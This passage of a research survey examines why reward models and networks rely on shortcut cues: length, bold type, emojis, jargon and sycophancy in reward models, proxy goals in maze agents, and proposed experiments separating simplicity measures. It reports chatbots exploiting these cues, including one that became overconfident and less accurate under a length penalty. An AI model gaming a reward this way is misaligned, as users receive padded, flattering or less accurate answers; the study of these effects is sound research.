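In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained reward models on three datasets. WebGPT contains human choices between answers to general questions, and Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair, one from a prompt designed to make it worse. The researchers then used each reward model to train a chatbot with PPO.

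| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that favour the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Chatbot's average answer in tokens, before and after training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
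| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To find the share of the reward gain not due to length, the researchers grouped the answers by length, in ranges of 20 tokens, and measured how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT it hardly rose, so nearly the whole gain came from writing longer answers. The share not due to length was higher on Stack, partly because the chatbot's answers there were already close to the maximum length.

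The last row comes from chatbots trained on length alone, without a reward model. Their reward was 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when an answer reaches a target length L. Language models imitating human judges compared their answers with those of the untrained chatbot, and the length-only chatbots won about as often as chatbots trained with a reward model. Any preference the judges have for long answers cannot fully explain this result. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the untrained chatbot, the selected answers were longer than the length-only chatbots' answers on WebGPT and RLCD, but won only 48 and 52 per cent of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a penalty for drifting away from the untrained chatbot ruled out repetitive padding, so the chatbot had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

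### Lists, bold type and emojis

Formatting has similar effects. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, found that people choose answers with lists, bold type and exclamation marks more often, and that GPT-4 usually favours the same features more strongly. For each kind of formatting, they also built 200 pairs of answers that differed only in that formatting. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold type in 89.5 per cent of pairs and the version with emojis in 86.75 per cent. The reward model FsfairX preferred bold type in 95.5 per cent but emojis in only 15 per cent, which roughly matched the patterns in its training data.

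Zhang and colleagues then removed every example containing bold type or lists from a preference dataset, and added pairs in which the formatted version of an answer beat the plain one. Adding bold pairs amounting to 0.7 per cent of the data, at most about 500 pairs, raised the reward model's preference for bold type from 57.5 to 88 per cent. The same proportion of list pairs raised its preference for lists from 51 to 77.5 per cent.

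### Predictivity or availability

It is tempting to conclude that reward models exaggerate these cues, since a slight imbalance in the labels turns into a strong preference. But the pairwise loss can produce this result without any bias. Suppose the longer answer wins with probability p and the network can tell nothing else about the two answers. The loss is then lowest when the longer answer's reward is higher by

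log(p / (1 − p)).

For p = 0.6, the difference is 0.41, and the model correctly gives the longer answer a 60 per cent chance of winning. But it still ranks the longer answer first every time. So when two answers differ in only one cue, a win rate near 100 per cent shows the direction of a preference but not its strength.

This limits what one can infer from the broadest comparison of cues, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which covers length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The researchers had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one cue at a time, then asked people and models to choose between the versions. Four reward models had trained on the same public collection of preferences, so the researchers could also measure how often each cue appeared in the preferred answers. When only one of two training answers was structured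 as a list, people had preferred the list 65.5 per cent of the time, compared with 54.4 per cent for jargon.

On the rewritten pairs, the cues had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of pairs, and in more than half of the pairs about jargon and vagueness. Disagreement was lowest for lists, because people liked lists too. These results show that the models' preferences are often wrong, but not that the models gave jargon more weight than the training labels warranted, because the measures record only which answer received the higher reward, not by how much.

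Making the cue useless and checking whether the preference survives separates the two explanations more directly. Singhal and colleagues balanced their data so that, for each difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter. The correlation between reward and length fell to about zero on WebGPT and Stack, as expected if the preference came from the labels, but on RLCD it fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Availability could explain the RLCD result, but so could other features of good answers that tend to make them longer, because the researchers measured the correlation on ordinary answers and did not vary length alone. Zhang and colleagues provide cleaner evidence. After they removed all examples of bold type from the training data, their model still favoured bold answers in 57.5 per cent of 200 pairs. The labels could not have taught this preference directly, so it probably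 came from the language model they started with. However, the preference is small and only about two standard errors above 50 per cent.

Another approach is to reduce the network's reliance on length and check its accuracy on held-out human choices. If the reliance was warranted, accuracy should fall. Singhal and colleagues added training pairs in which an answer to the prompt was preferred to an answer to a different prompt. On WebGPT, this cut the correlation with length from 0.72 to 0.35, while accuracy rose slightly, from 61.5 to 62.5 per cent. The results on the other two datasets were similar. The network could therefore learn other useful cues that ordinary training had underused. This is the best evidence in these studies that length is more available than its predictivity warrants, although the added pairs also taught the network something new about relevance.

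Singhal and colleagues' training data suggest how reward models come to rely on length. The models remained unsure about most pairs of answers. When they became confident and were right, the preferred answer was usually the longer one, and when they were confident but wrong, it was usually the shorter one. A minority of easy pairs that fit the length rule may therefore dominate what the network learns, much as gradient starvation would predict.

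### Current reward models

RM-Bench, a widely used benchmark, includes pairs of answers in which style conflicts with correctness. Each pair has a correct and an incorrect answer, and each answer is written in one of three styles: short, detailed, or detailed with formatting (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026, *Patterning in Practice*). In "Easy" pairs the correct answer has the richer style, in "Normal" pairs the styles match, and in "Hard" pairs the incorrect answer has the richer style. The table combines results from *Patterning in Practice* with those from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced reward models trained on 26 million carefully selected pairs.

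| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, older Skywork data | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| The same, with training pairs reweighted | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, older Skywork data | 70.5 | 74.2 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, V2 data | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, V2 data | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, V2 data | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |

In the two Llama rows, better and far more plentiful data raised accuracy on the Hard pairs by 37 points. Accuracy also varied among the three V2 models, which trained on the same pairs. Style was equally predictive for all of them, but the smallest did little better than chance when style and correctness conflicted. It was also the weakest on Normal pairs, where style gives no help. A network that judges quality poorly benefits more from relying on style, so these models probably differ in how available quality is to them,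 rather than how available style is.

Wang and colleagues kept the model and the training pairs fixed and changed only the weight given to each pair. They estimated how giving each pair more weight would change the losses on the Easy and Hard sets, then retrained with weights chosen to raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss. Accuracy on Hard pairs rose by 14.2 points and overall accuracy hardly changed. The estimates used losses on RM-Bench itself, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. The same weights also reduced the bias in smaller and larger Gemma models, and partly in a Llama model. This favours predictivity as the explanation, because weights computed for one network would be unlikely to help others if the bias came mainly from how each network processes style.

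Reward models do worse on real human choices than on RM-Bench. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) collected pairs from a public chatbot comparison site in which people had preferred the answer with the less favourable style. Five reward models matched the human choice in 33 per cent of these pairs on average, and the best matched it in 51 per cent.

Some recent reward models have the opposite problem and penalise padding. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) padded correct solutions to school mathematics problems from about 170 words to about 480. Padding made an older reward model score the correct solution above an incorrect one more often. It had the reverse effect on several newer models, which were trained on data selected to prevent a preference for length. Yet on a general benchmark, the rewards of one of these newer models, the Llama-based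 Skywork-Reward-V2, still had a rank correlation of 0.27 with length. A model can therefore penalise padding in mathematics and still give longer answers higher rewards overall.

### Separating, reversing and penalising the cue

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two output layers, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). The sum of the two rewards enters the pairwise loss, and for answers of length ℓ training also minimises

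|ρ(r_Q, ℓ)| − ρ(r_L, ℓ),

where ρ is the correlation across a batch. This pushes everything that correlates with length into r_L, which the developers discard before they train the chatbot. The correlation between r_Q and length fell to about zero, while accuracy on human choices fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 per cent, even though people had chosen the longer answer in 66 per cent of the test pairs. This supports the view that ordinary reward models rely on length more than they need to.

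The separation was still incomplete. When people had preferred the shorter answer, accuracy rose only from 39.3 to 45.4 per cent, and it was still 82.4 per cent when they had preferred the longer one. One possible reason is that the reward can be uncorrelated with length across many prompts but still follow length among answers to the same prompt. Another is that the reward model uses other cues that make an answer longer, such as the amount of detail.

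Bharadwaj and colleagues instead trained the reward model on counterfactual pairs. They took training pairs in which neither answer showed a given cue, rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and kept the original chosen answer as the preferred one. The model's disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy. Because the cue marks the losing answer in every new pair, the method trains the model to penalise the cue rather than give it no weight. This helps when the model originally overvalued the cue relative to people, but otherwise it overcorrects.

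Penalising length can lead a model to exploit another cue instead. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama chatbot with a reward from which they subtracted a penalty proportional to the number of tokens. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels. Hedging takes words, and reward models tend to prefer confident answers, so both the penalty and the reward model favoured less hedging. Similarly, Scimeca and colleagues' image classifiers switched to scale once colour no longer predicted the label.

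Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, because the outcome depends on what the chatbot writes after training. They surveyed 30 published studies of corrections, and none reported enough information to determine which had happened.

### What the simplicity measures predict

Length is simple by every applicable measure. In Python, "prefer the longer answer" is `len(a)>len(b)`, and other style cues are nearly as short. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures such cues by counting characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold type. Comparing lengths requires only one threshold on the difference between two counts. Replacing one token with another never changes the number of tokens, so length has the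 lowest possible sensitivity. Length also seems easy to read linearly. Fein and colleagues largely closed the gap between padded and unpadded solutions by removing a single direction from the last hidden layer of their reward models, although they did this after training, not before.

Quality is complex by the same measures. No short program recognises a correct answer, and changing one digit can make a solution wrong. None of these studies measured the prequential code length of either cue, but it would almost certainly be shorter for length than for quality. A preference for length over quality is therefore consistent with all the measures, and with the view that networks rely on what they learn fastest, so it isn't evidence for any one of these explanations over the others.

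Two style cues of similar complexity would make a better test. A program can detect either bold type or lists by counting a marker. Zhang and colleagues report that bold type dominated when they added equal numbers of bold and list pairs. When they added only one of the cues, which preference was stronger depended on the share of biased pairs. At 0.14 per cent, the preference for lists was stronger (71.5 per cent, against 61 per cent for bold type), but at 0.7 per cent, the preference for bold type was stronger (88 per cent, against 77.5 per cent for lists). A fixed complexity for each cue does not explain this reversal.

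Sycophancy is a possible exception to the rule that reward models adopt linear cues. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The models favoured the wrong answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. Removing one direction did not solve the problem, because it also made the models favour agreement less when the user was right. Agreement may still be easy to decode, since the same direction may carry both agreement and useful information about correctness. To tell whether reward models favour agreement despite its complexity, we would also need to know how often the training labels rewarded it, which Fein and colleagues did not measure.

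## How many disambiguating examples move a network off a cue

A conflict test shows which of two cues a network prefers, but not how strongly. Two networks may both label a red square by its colour, even though one would switch to shape after ten disambiguating examples and the other only after ten thousand. The number of examples needed to overturn a preference measures its strength, and researchers can compare that number with a theory's prediction.

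### Bits per disambiguating example

Suppose a proxy rule is 300 bits shorter than the intended rule, and each rule gives 99 per cent probability to the label it predicts. On an ordinary training example the rules agree, so encoding the label takes −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.01 bits, with either rule. On a disambiguating example the proxy gives the true label a probability of 1 per cent, so encoding the label with the proxy takes −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits. In a two-part code, the intended rule gives the shorter total once the proxy's extra label bits exceed 300, which takes 46 disambiguating examples.

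This calculation does not depend on the size of the training set. Forty-six examples overturn the proxy whether they make up 0.46 per cent of a set of 10,000 or 0.0046 per cent of a set of a million. If the code can also adjust each rule's confidence to fit the data, the number needed is 31 in the smaller set and 18 in the larger one, because each mistake adds more to the description length when the rule is more confident. The description-length account thus predicts that the number of disambiguating examples matters much more than their share of the training set.

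This prediction assumes that the two rules do equally well on ordinary examples. If the intended cue is noisier, the proxy also saves δ bits on each of the m ordinary examples. With ΔL for the difference in rule length and c for the bits the proxy loses on each disambiguating example, the intended rule needs k such examples, where

k · c > ΔL + m · δ.

For δ = 0.05, k is about 120 when m is 10,000 and about 7,600 when m is a million. In large training sets the last term dominates, so whether the network moves off the cue depends mainly on the share of disambiguating examples.

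On the speed account, the share of disambiguating examples matters even when both cues are perfectly clean. Once the network has learned the proxy, ordinary examples produce almost no error, and only the disambiguating ones still push it towards the intended cue. If their share is s, their contribution to the average gradient is proportional to s, so learning the intended cue takes time roughly proportional to 1/s.

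The two accounts disagree when training runs for a fixed number of steps, because adding ordinary examples then dilutes the gradient from the disambiguating ones but doesn't change the description-length prediction. They agree when training runs for a fixed number of passes through the data. A larger training set then gets more steps, so the network still trains on each disambiguating example the same number of times, and both accounts predict that the number of these examples matters.

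### Grammatical cues against surface cues

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used such counts to compare language models with different amounts of pretraining. It paired each of four grammatical cues with each of five surface cues, which gave 20 tasks. The grammatical cues included whether the main verb ends in "-ing" and whether the sentence contains an irregular past tense. The surface cues included sentence length, title case and the presence of the word "the".

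They pretrained twelve RoBERTa models on 1 million to 1 billion words and added the public RoBERTa model, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each model on 10,000 sentences, of which 0, 10, 30 or 100 were disambiguating examples whose labels followed the grammatical cue. The conflict tests used sentence templates that were not in the training set, so a model could not pass by recognising a template.

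Models pretrained on more text needed fewer disambiguating examples to favour the grammatical cue. Models pretrained on 1 million words never fully switched to it. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words began to favour it between 30 and 100 examples, and those pretrained on 1 billion words between 10 and 30. The public model often favoured it without any disambiguating examples.

When Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned the less pretrained models on sentences where only one cue predicted the label, most learned the cue almost perfectly. Models with little pretraining learned two grammatical cues poorly, and the researchers excluded the failed runs from the comparison. Because the less pretrained models could already learn most of the grammatical cues, further pretraining mainly changed which cue the models used.

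At 6.6 bits per example, the surface cue's advantage would be 200 to 660 bits after 10 million or 100 million words of pretraining, 66 to 200 bits after 1 billion, and close to zero after 30 billion. The exact figures depend on the assumed confidence of 99 per cent, but the decline does not. All the models pretrained on 10 million words or more had the same architecture and size. The rules were the same for every model, so their description lengths in a fixed programming language can't explain the decline. If simplicity explains the result, it has to be simplicity relative to the pretrained network, with grammatical rules taking fewer bits to describe as pretraining continues.

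The surface cues also differed in ways that their written rules do not predict. Most models ignored sentence length even without disambiguating examples, but they strongly preferred title case to grammar. Both rules are short in Python (`len(s.split())>10` and `s.istitle()`), and sentence length is the less sensitive cue.

### Abandoning one cue without adopting the other

When title case competed with irregular verbs, the models pretrained on 1 million words eventually stopped relying on title case but never came to rely on the grammatical cue. In *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) had studied this kind of partial change in LSTMs without pretraining. The inputs were number sequences like those of Lovering and colleagues, and the surface cue was the presence of the number 2. They started with 200,000 ambiguous sequences and added up to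 100,000 with only the surface cue and up to 100,000 with only the intended cue.

The effect of disambiguating examples depended on how hard the intended cue was to extract. When the intended cue was the presence of the number 1, with a prequential code of 280 bits, the network followed it even if only one sequence had the surface cue (the number 2) alone for every 10,000 that had both cues. When the intended cue was a pair of equal neighbours, with a code of 250,000 bits, the network could still fail to use it reliably even if the two kinds of sequence were equally common. The network stopped following the number 2, but it learned to detect equal neighbours only if the training set also contained very many sequences with the intended cue alone.

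Part of the reason is that sequences with only the surface cue fit the rule "answer 1 if both cues are present", and only sequences with the intended cue alone can contradict it. When there were ten or fewer sequences with only the intended cue, the network's errors on that kind did not fall, however many sequences had only the surface cue.

Small numbers of disambiguating examples could also make a network falsely appear to have switched to the intended cue if an experimenter tested only one kind of conflict. With up to about 2,000 sequences that had only the intended cue, accuracy on such sequences rose, but accuracy on sequences with neither cue stayed flat or fell. Jha and colleagues infer that the network had merely begun to answer 1 when there was no 2.

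### A few hundred sentences for BERT

McCoy and colleagues stopped BERT from relying on the word-overlap heuristic by training it on 30,000 examples built like their HANS test, about 8 per cent of the size of the MNLI training set. To find out how many examples were necessary, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) tried 101, 405 and 1,215 in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*. They made the most effective examples by swapping the subject and object of an MNLI sentence and labelling the result as not implied by the original. For instance, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" does not imply "16 El Grecos contain this small collection".

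On HANS pairs with swapped subjects and objects, BERT scored 53 per cent after training with 101 of these examples and 100 per cent with 405, which is about 0.1 per cent of the training set. Its accuracy on MNLI did not change. The training also helped with constructions absent from the added examples. With 1,215 examples, accuracy rose from 41 to 89 per cent on conflicting pairs with a prepositional phrase, and from 28 to 73 per cent on all pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic.

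BERT's accuracy on passive sentences, however, reached only 13 per cent. Adding passive sentences to the training data instead gave 1 per cent. Min and colleagues suggest that pretraining had taught BERT to represent subjects and objects but not how the passive works, so a few examples could get it to use subjects and objects but could not teach it the passive. In the RoBERTa results, too, the number of examples needed depended on what the network had already learned.

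A disambiguating example's content therefore matters as well as its presence. The 261 MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic did not stop BERT from adopting it, perhaps because many of them contain a negation and a network can handle those separately. The bits-per-example calculation omits this possibility because it compares only two rules and counts the same number of bits against the proxy for every exception. A real network can also keep the proxy and add a simple rule for some of the exceptions.

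### Rare levels in reinforcement learning

In the maze games of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a disambiguating example is a level in which the proxy goal and the intended goal require different behaviour. They varied the share of these levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent. With ordinary training, agents went to the usual corner instead of the cheese, or collected too many keys, until the share reached about 10 per cent. When the proxy was the dish on which the cheese usually lay, the threshold was about 1 per cent. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had prevented this kind of failure by changing 2 per cent of levels, but they did not try smaller shares.

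By one theorem, an agent can still learn to pursue a proxy if the levels that distinguish it from the true goal are rare enough. If these levels make up a fraction α of training and the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, a policy that always pursues the proxy earns an average reward at most α below the best possible. Training that stops within ε of the best possible average can therefore end with this policy whenever α ≤ ε. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, and it doesn't predict which goal the agent will learn, because the proof assumes nothing about which goals training favors.

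The researchers lowered the threshold by choosing training levels according to regret, the reward an agent misses compared with the best policy for that level:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

An agent that heads for the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when the cheese is elsewhere but within reach. One method stores the 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent only on those. Another, called ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels to produce more useful ones. In the corner game, every regret-based method trained agents to go to the cheese when α was 1 per cent, and some succeeded at lower values. ACCEL succeeded in all three games at every α above zero, provided that it received exact regrets from a program that solved each level.

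Choosing the levels with the lowest reward does not work. In the corner game, this rule filled most of the store with mazes where the cheese was out of reach, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels.

Regret-based training failed in the keys-and-chests game when regret had to be estimated from experience. The estimate assumed that the highest reward an agent had earned on a level was the highest possible. Chests were scarce in the disambiguating levels, so agents seldom earned a high reward by chance, and the estimated regret was too low. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. The methods also had no disambiguating levels to select when α was zero, unless the edits could create them.

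None of these changes in training altered the complexity of either goal, so the threshold depends on how often the agent meets informative levels as well as how strongly it prefers the proxy. It also depends on signal strength, since the 1 per cent threshold for the dish comes from agents that received six copies of the grid marking the dish.

### Count against share

The next table gives the thresholds in both units. The count for the maze agents is based on about 1.6 million levels in 200 million training steps, which is how many they would see if each of the 256 parallel games started a new level at every update. Agents in the keys-and-chests game trained for twice as long.

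| Network | Cues | Share needed | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, 1 billion words | grammar, surface cues | 0.1–0.3% | 10–30 |
| RoBERTa, 10–100 million words | grammar, surface cues | 0.3–1% | 30–100 |
| BERT | swapped subject and object, word overlap | 0.03–0.14% | 101–405 |
| Maze agent | cheese, dish | about 1% | about 16,000 |
| Maze agent | cheese, corner | about 10% | about 160,000 |
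| Maze agent | chests, keys | about 10% | about 310,000 |

Comparisons between networks can reverse depending on whether disambiguating examples are measured by number or as a share of the training data. BERT needed a smaller share than the RoBERTa models pretrained on up to 100 million words, but a larger number. The maze agents needed far more disambiguating examples than the language models, and in two of the three games a much larger share. This is unsurprising because the agents started from random weights and learned from rewards instead of labels.

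None of these studies varied the number of disambiguating examples and their share of the training set independently. Warstadt and colleagues kept the training set at 10,000 sentences, so number and share always rose together. Jha and colleagues also started from one fixed training set and say that they cannot tell which of the two matters.

In the coloured-digit experiment of Marty and colleagues, colour indicated the wrong label in a quarter of the training images, whatever the size of the training set. The networks still shifted from relying on colour to relying on the digit as the training set grew, so the share of disambiguating images cannot alone determine which cue a network relies on.

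Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) report the opposite case in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs where nearly all the blond people were women. They gave the rare blond men extra weight, so that each combination of hair colour and sex counted equally in the loss. Networks large enough to fit every photograph still misclassified more than 60 per cent of the worst-performing group. The researchers then discarded photographs at random until all four groups were as small as the group of blond men, which left 3.4 per cent of the data. The worst-group error fell to 15.1 per cent although the network had seen no additional blond men, so the number of disambiguating examples alone does not predict whether a network relies on a cue either.

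The simplest explanation based on learning speed does not easily explain this result, because the extra weight had already given the blond men an equal share of the loss. Sagawa and colleagues propose that large networks tend to learn the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. A network that relies on sex has to memorise only the exceptions, while one that relies on hair colour has to memorise every photograph in which the hair is hard to judge, and the number of such photographs grows with the whole training set.

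For a linear model with many noise inputs, they prove that the squared size of the weights can stay below a bound proportional to the number of exceptions if the model uses the proxy, but must grow with the total number of examples if it uses the noisier intended cue. Training favours smaller weights, so the cue the model uses depends on the share of examples that are exceptions. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) also shows theoretically that discarding majority examples helps in a model with random features.

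The term m · δ in the description-length inequality allows for the same effect. Discarding ordinary photographs reduces m, which shrinks the proxy's advantage. The blond-hair result is therefore compatible with a description-length account as long as the intended cue is noisy. The prediction that only the number of disambiguating examples matters still needs a test with two clean cues.

Longer training of the maze agents comes close to such a test, since each goal has a clear target. When 0.1 per cent of levels were disambiguating, agents still tended to seek the dish after 200 million steps, when they had met about 1,600 such levels. They gradually stopped as training continued to 1,500 million steps and about 12,000 disambiguating levels. When the share was 0.01 per cent, even the longest training included only about 1,200 of these levels, and agents still tended to seek the dish. These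 results fit a threshold in the number of disambiguating levels, but they fit the speed account equally well, because the number of training steps rose along with the number of levels.

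## Designing cue pairs on which the measures disagree

In many competing-cue experiments, the winning cue is the simpler one by every measure. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks both to copy one bit and to compute the parity of four others. They noted that parity was harder by several overlapping measures, including the size of the smallest network that can compute it and the number of training steps and examples needed to learn it. A linear readout could also recover the copied bit from an untrained network with at least 98 per cent accuracy. If a network relied on the copied bit when either cue could solve the task, the result would fit every account of simplicity and so favour none of them.

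Linear rules and low-sensitivity rules tend to coincide, partly for mathematical reasons. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) explains that a low-sensitivity rule can be approximated by a linear function or by a sum of functions that each combine only a few bits. But a rule that combines just two bits can have low sensitivity without being linear.

### Exclusive-or against majority

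The first pair uses 17-bit strings. One cue is the exclusive-or of two bits, which is 1 when they differ. The other is the majority value of the remaining 15 bits.

Exclusive-or changes whenever either of its two bits flips, so its average sensitivity is 2. Flipping one of the majority cue's fifteen bits changes the result only if the other fourteen split seven to seven, which happens in 3,432 of 16,384 cases, or 20.9 per cent. Its average sensitivity is therefore 15 × 0.209 = 3.14. Majority is the more sensitive cue, but it requires only one flat boundary, while exclusive-or requires two.

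In Python, the program for exclusive-or of the first two bits, `sum(x[:2])==1`, is about as long as the program for majority of the remaining bits, `sum(x[2:])>7`. A formula made of "and", "or" and "not" needs four mentions of input bits for exclusive-or but at least 64 for majority. Because the comparison depends on the language, an experimenter has to name the language before running the test.

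To build the training set, one draws random strings, discards those on which the two cues disagree, and labels each remaining string with the answer both cues give. Half of the 131,072 possible strings remain. The discarded half are used as conflict tests, with 32,768 strings for each direction of disagreement.

Changing the number of voters changes whether majority or exclusive-or has the lower average sensitivity. The average sensitivity of majority is 1.5 with three voters, 1.88 with five, 2.19 with seven and 3.14 with fifteen, while that of exclusive-or stays at 2. If networks prefer low sensitivity, they should follow majority when it has three or five voters and exclusive-or when it has seven or more. If they prefer linear cues, they should follow majority throughout. Random bits can fill the unused positions to keep the input length fixed. With bits written as −1 and +1, signal strength,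 measured as half the distance between the class averages, falls only from 0.87 with three voters to 0.81 with fifteen. Signal strength would therefore be unlikely to explain a switch from majority to exclusive-or between five and seven voters, but the experimenter would still have to check how learning speed changes with the number of voters.

### Parity against an arbitrary table

The second pair sets program length against nearly every other measure. Rommens, Traversa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models*, explain why these measures can disagree. They prove that the parity of k bits cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one bit, yet a very short program can compute it. Conversely, a sum of inputs with random weights has no interactions between inputs, but its description must list every weight.

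On strings of 19 bits, one cue is the parity of fifteen bits, which has an average sensitivity of 15. The other cue is the entry for the remaining four bits in a fixed table of sixteen answers, eight 1s and eight 0s in random order. Changing any one of those four bits changes the answer with probability 8/15, so the average sensitivity is about 2.1. Parity can be computed by `sum(x[4:])%2`, but a program for the other cue must contain the table, which adds 16 bits if written out in full.

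A change of programming language could outweigh a margin of only 16 bits, so a table on eight bits is safer. It takes about 250 bits to state, and a language chosen in advance can shorten only a tiny fraction of such tables by 20 bits or more. Its average sensitivity is still only about 4. The experimenter should also draw several tables, because a random one is occasionally a simple rule. For example, 30 of the 12,870 balanced tables on four bits are a parity of some of the bits or its opposite.

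### What each account predicts

| Networks prefer the cue with… | Exclusive-or or majority of fifteen | Parity of fifteen or four-bit table |
|---|---|---|
| fewer linear pieces | majority (1 against 2) | table (parity needs 15 parallel planes) |
| lower average sensitivity | exclusive-or (2 against 3.14) | table (about 2.1 against 15) |
| lower degree | exclusive-or (2 against 15) | table (at most 4 against 15) |
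| shorter Python program | no clear preference | parity |
| higher linear decodability from raw bits | majority | table, for almost every draw |
| stronger signal | majority (0.81 against 0) | table (about 0.5 against 0) |
| shorter prequential code or higher extractability | probably majority | almost certainly table |
| faster learning | probably majority | almost certainly table |

The last two rows are guesses that the experimenter should replace with measurements. Majority correlates with each of its bits from the start, which should help gradient descent, but the network has to find fifteen relevant bits instead of two.

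If a network followed exclusive-or in the first pair and the table in the second, that would support a preference for low sensitivity or low degree. Changing the number of voters in the majority cue can separate these two, because exclusive-or always has the lower degree but has the lower sensitivity only when there are seven or more voters. If the network followed majority and the table, that would instead support linearity, signal strength or learning speed. In the second pair, only a choice of parity would favour program length, so that pair can provide strong evidence against program length but little evidence about which of its rivals is right.

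Another pair would set program length against linearity while keeping sensitivity similar. Exclusive-or of two bits could compete with a weighted vote of eight bits, with weights drawn at random. The vote is linear and has an average sensitivity of at most 2.2. Listing precise weights would overstate its program length, because many sets of weights give the same outputs. There are about 1.8 × 10¹³ linear rules on eight bits, so 44 bits are enough to specify any of them.

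### Separating speed from complexity

If the network relied on the majority cue in the first experiment, either the cue's linearity or its learning speed could explain the result. Experimenters can separate these explanations by making the same rule faster or slower to learn.

Amplitude is the easiest property to change. The experimenter first trains the network on each cue alone, with the other cue's bits random, and records how long each takes to learn. The experimenter then scales up the numbers that encode the two exclusive-or bits until both cues take equally long. A pure speed account then predicts no consistent preference, but the number of linear pieces still predicts majority. If the experimenter scales up the exclusive-or bits further, the speed account predicts that the network will prefer exclusive-or. Since amplitude can affect a network's output as well as its learning, as in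 the two-input model, the conflict tests should include strings in which all bits have the same amplitude.

In a transformer, one can scale the vectors that represent the chosen tokens. This is better than repeating a token, which also lowers the cue's sensitivity. Scaling does not isolate speed completely, because it may also change how easily a linear readout recovers the cue from the untrained network's hidden layers. The experimenter should therefore measure decodability again at each amplitude.

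Frequency is harder to use in a contest because a rarer cue is also less predictive. If changing a cue's frequency reversed which cue the network relied on, this would show that rule complexity alone does not determine the outcome, but not whether speed or predictivity caused the change.

An experiment can vary the order of training while keeping both rules and the final training data the same. One network learns exclusive-or first and another learns majority first, and then both train on data that fit either cue. If each network relies on the cue it learned first, the rules' complexity alone cannot explain which cue a network uses.

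Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, ran a similar experiment with photographs of ten kinds of object, each overlaid with one of ten textures. In the first stage of training, the texture matched the object only at chance. After this stage, two convolutional networks classified, on average, 30.5 per cent of images whose object and texture conflicted by the object and 6.8 per cent by the texture. In the second stage, the texture became highly predictive. After one pass through these data, the networks classified 4.7 per cent of the conflicting images by the object and 82.7 per cent by the texture. After 48 passes, they classified all of them by the texture.

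The networks had learned the objects poorly, which weakens this as evidence against a lasting advantage for the cue learned first. They still made many errors that learning the texture could reduce, so gradient starvation would not have protected the object cue. In a similar experiment with textured digits, a small convolutional network was first trained with the texture matching 25 per cent of labels. After one pass through the second stage, it still classified 63.3 per cent of conflicting images by the digit. A fair test of training order should continue the first stage until the network makes almost no errors, then repeat the conflict tests at several points in the second stage.

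### Controls

An experiment with these pairs needs the following controls.

- Both cues should predict every training label. Otherwise, a network might use one of them simply because it is more often right.
- Each cue should give the answer 1 on half of all strings. Untrained networks favour rules that give nearly always the same answer, according to *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), so an unbalanced cue could have an advantage unrelated to linearity or sensitivity.
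- The same network must be able to learn each cue alone, with the same number of examples and training steps. If it cannot, its reliance on the other cue shows an inability, not a preference. Training accuracy helps to diagnose a failure. One of Paren's transformers fitted 99.3 per cent of 2,400 examples of an 18-bit parity cue but scored only 53.7 per cent on new ones, so it had memorised them. The one that stayed at chance with 80,000 examples had fitted just 50.6 per cent of them, so it needed more time.
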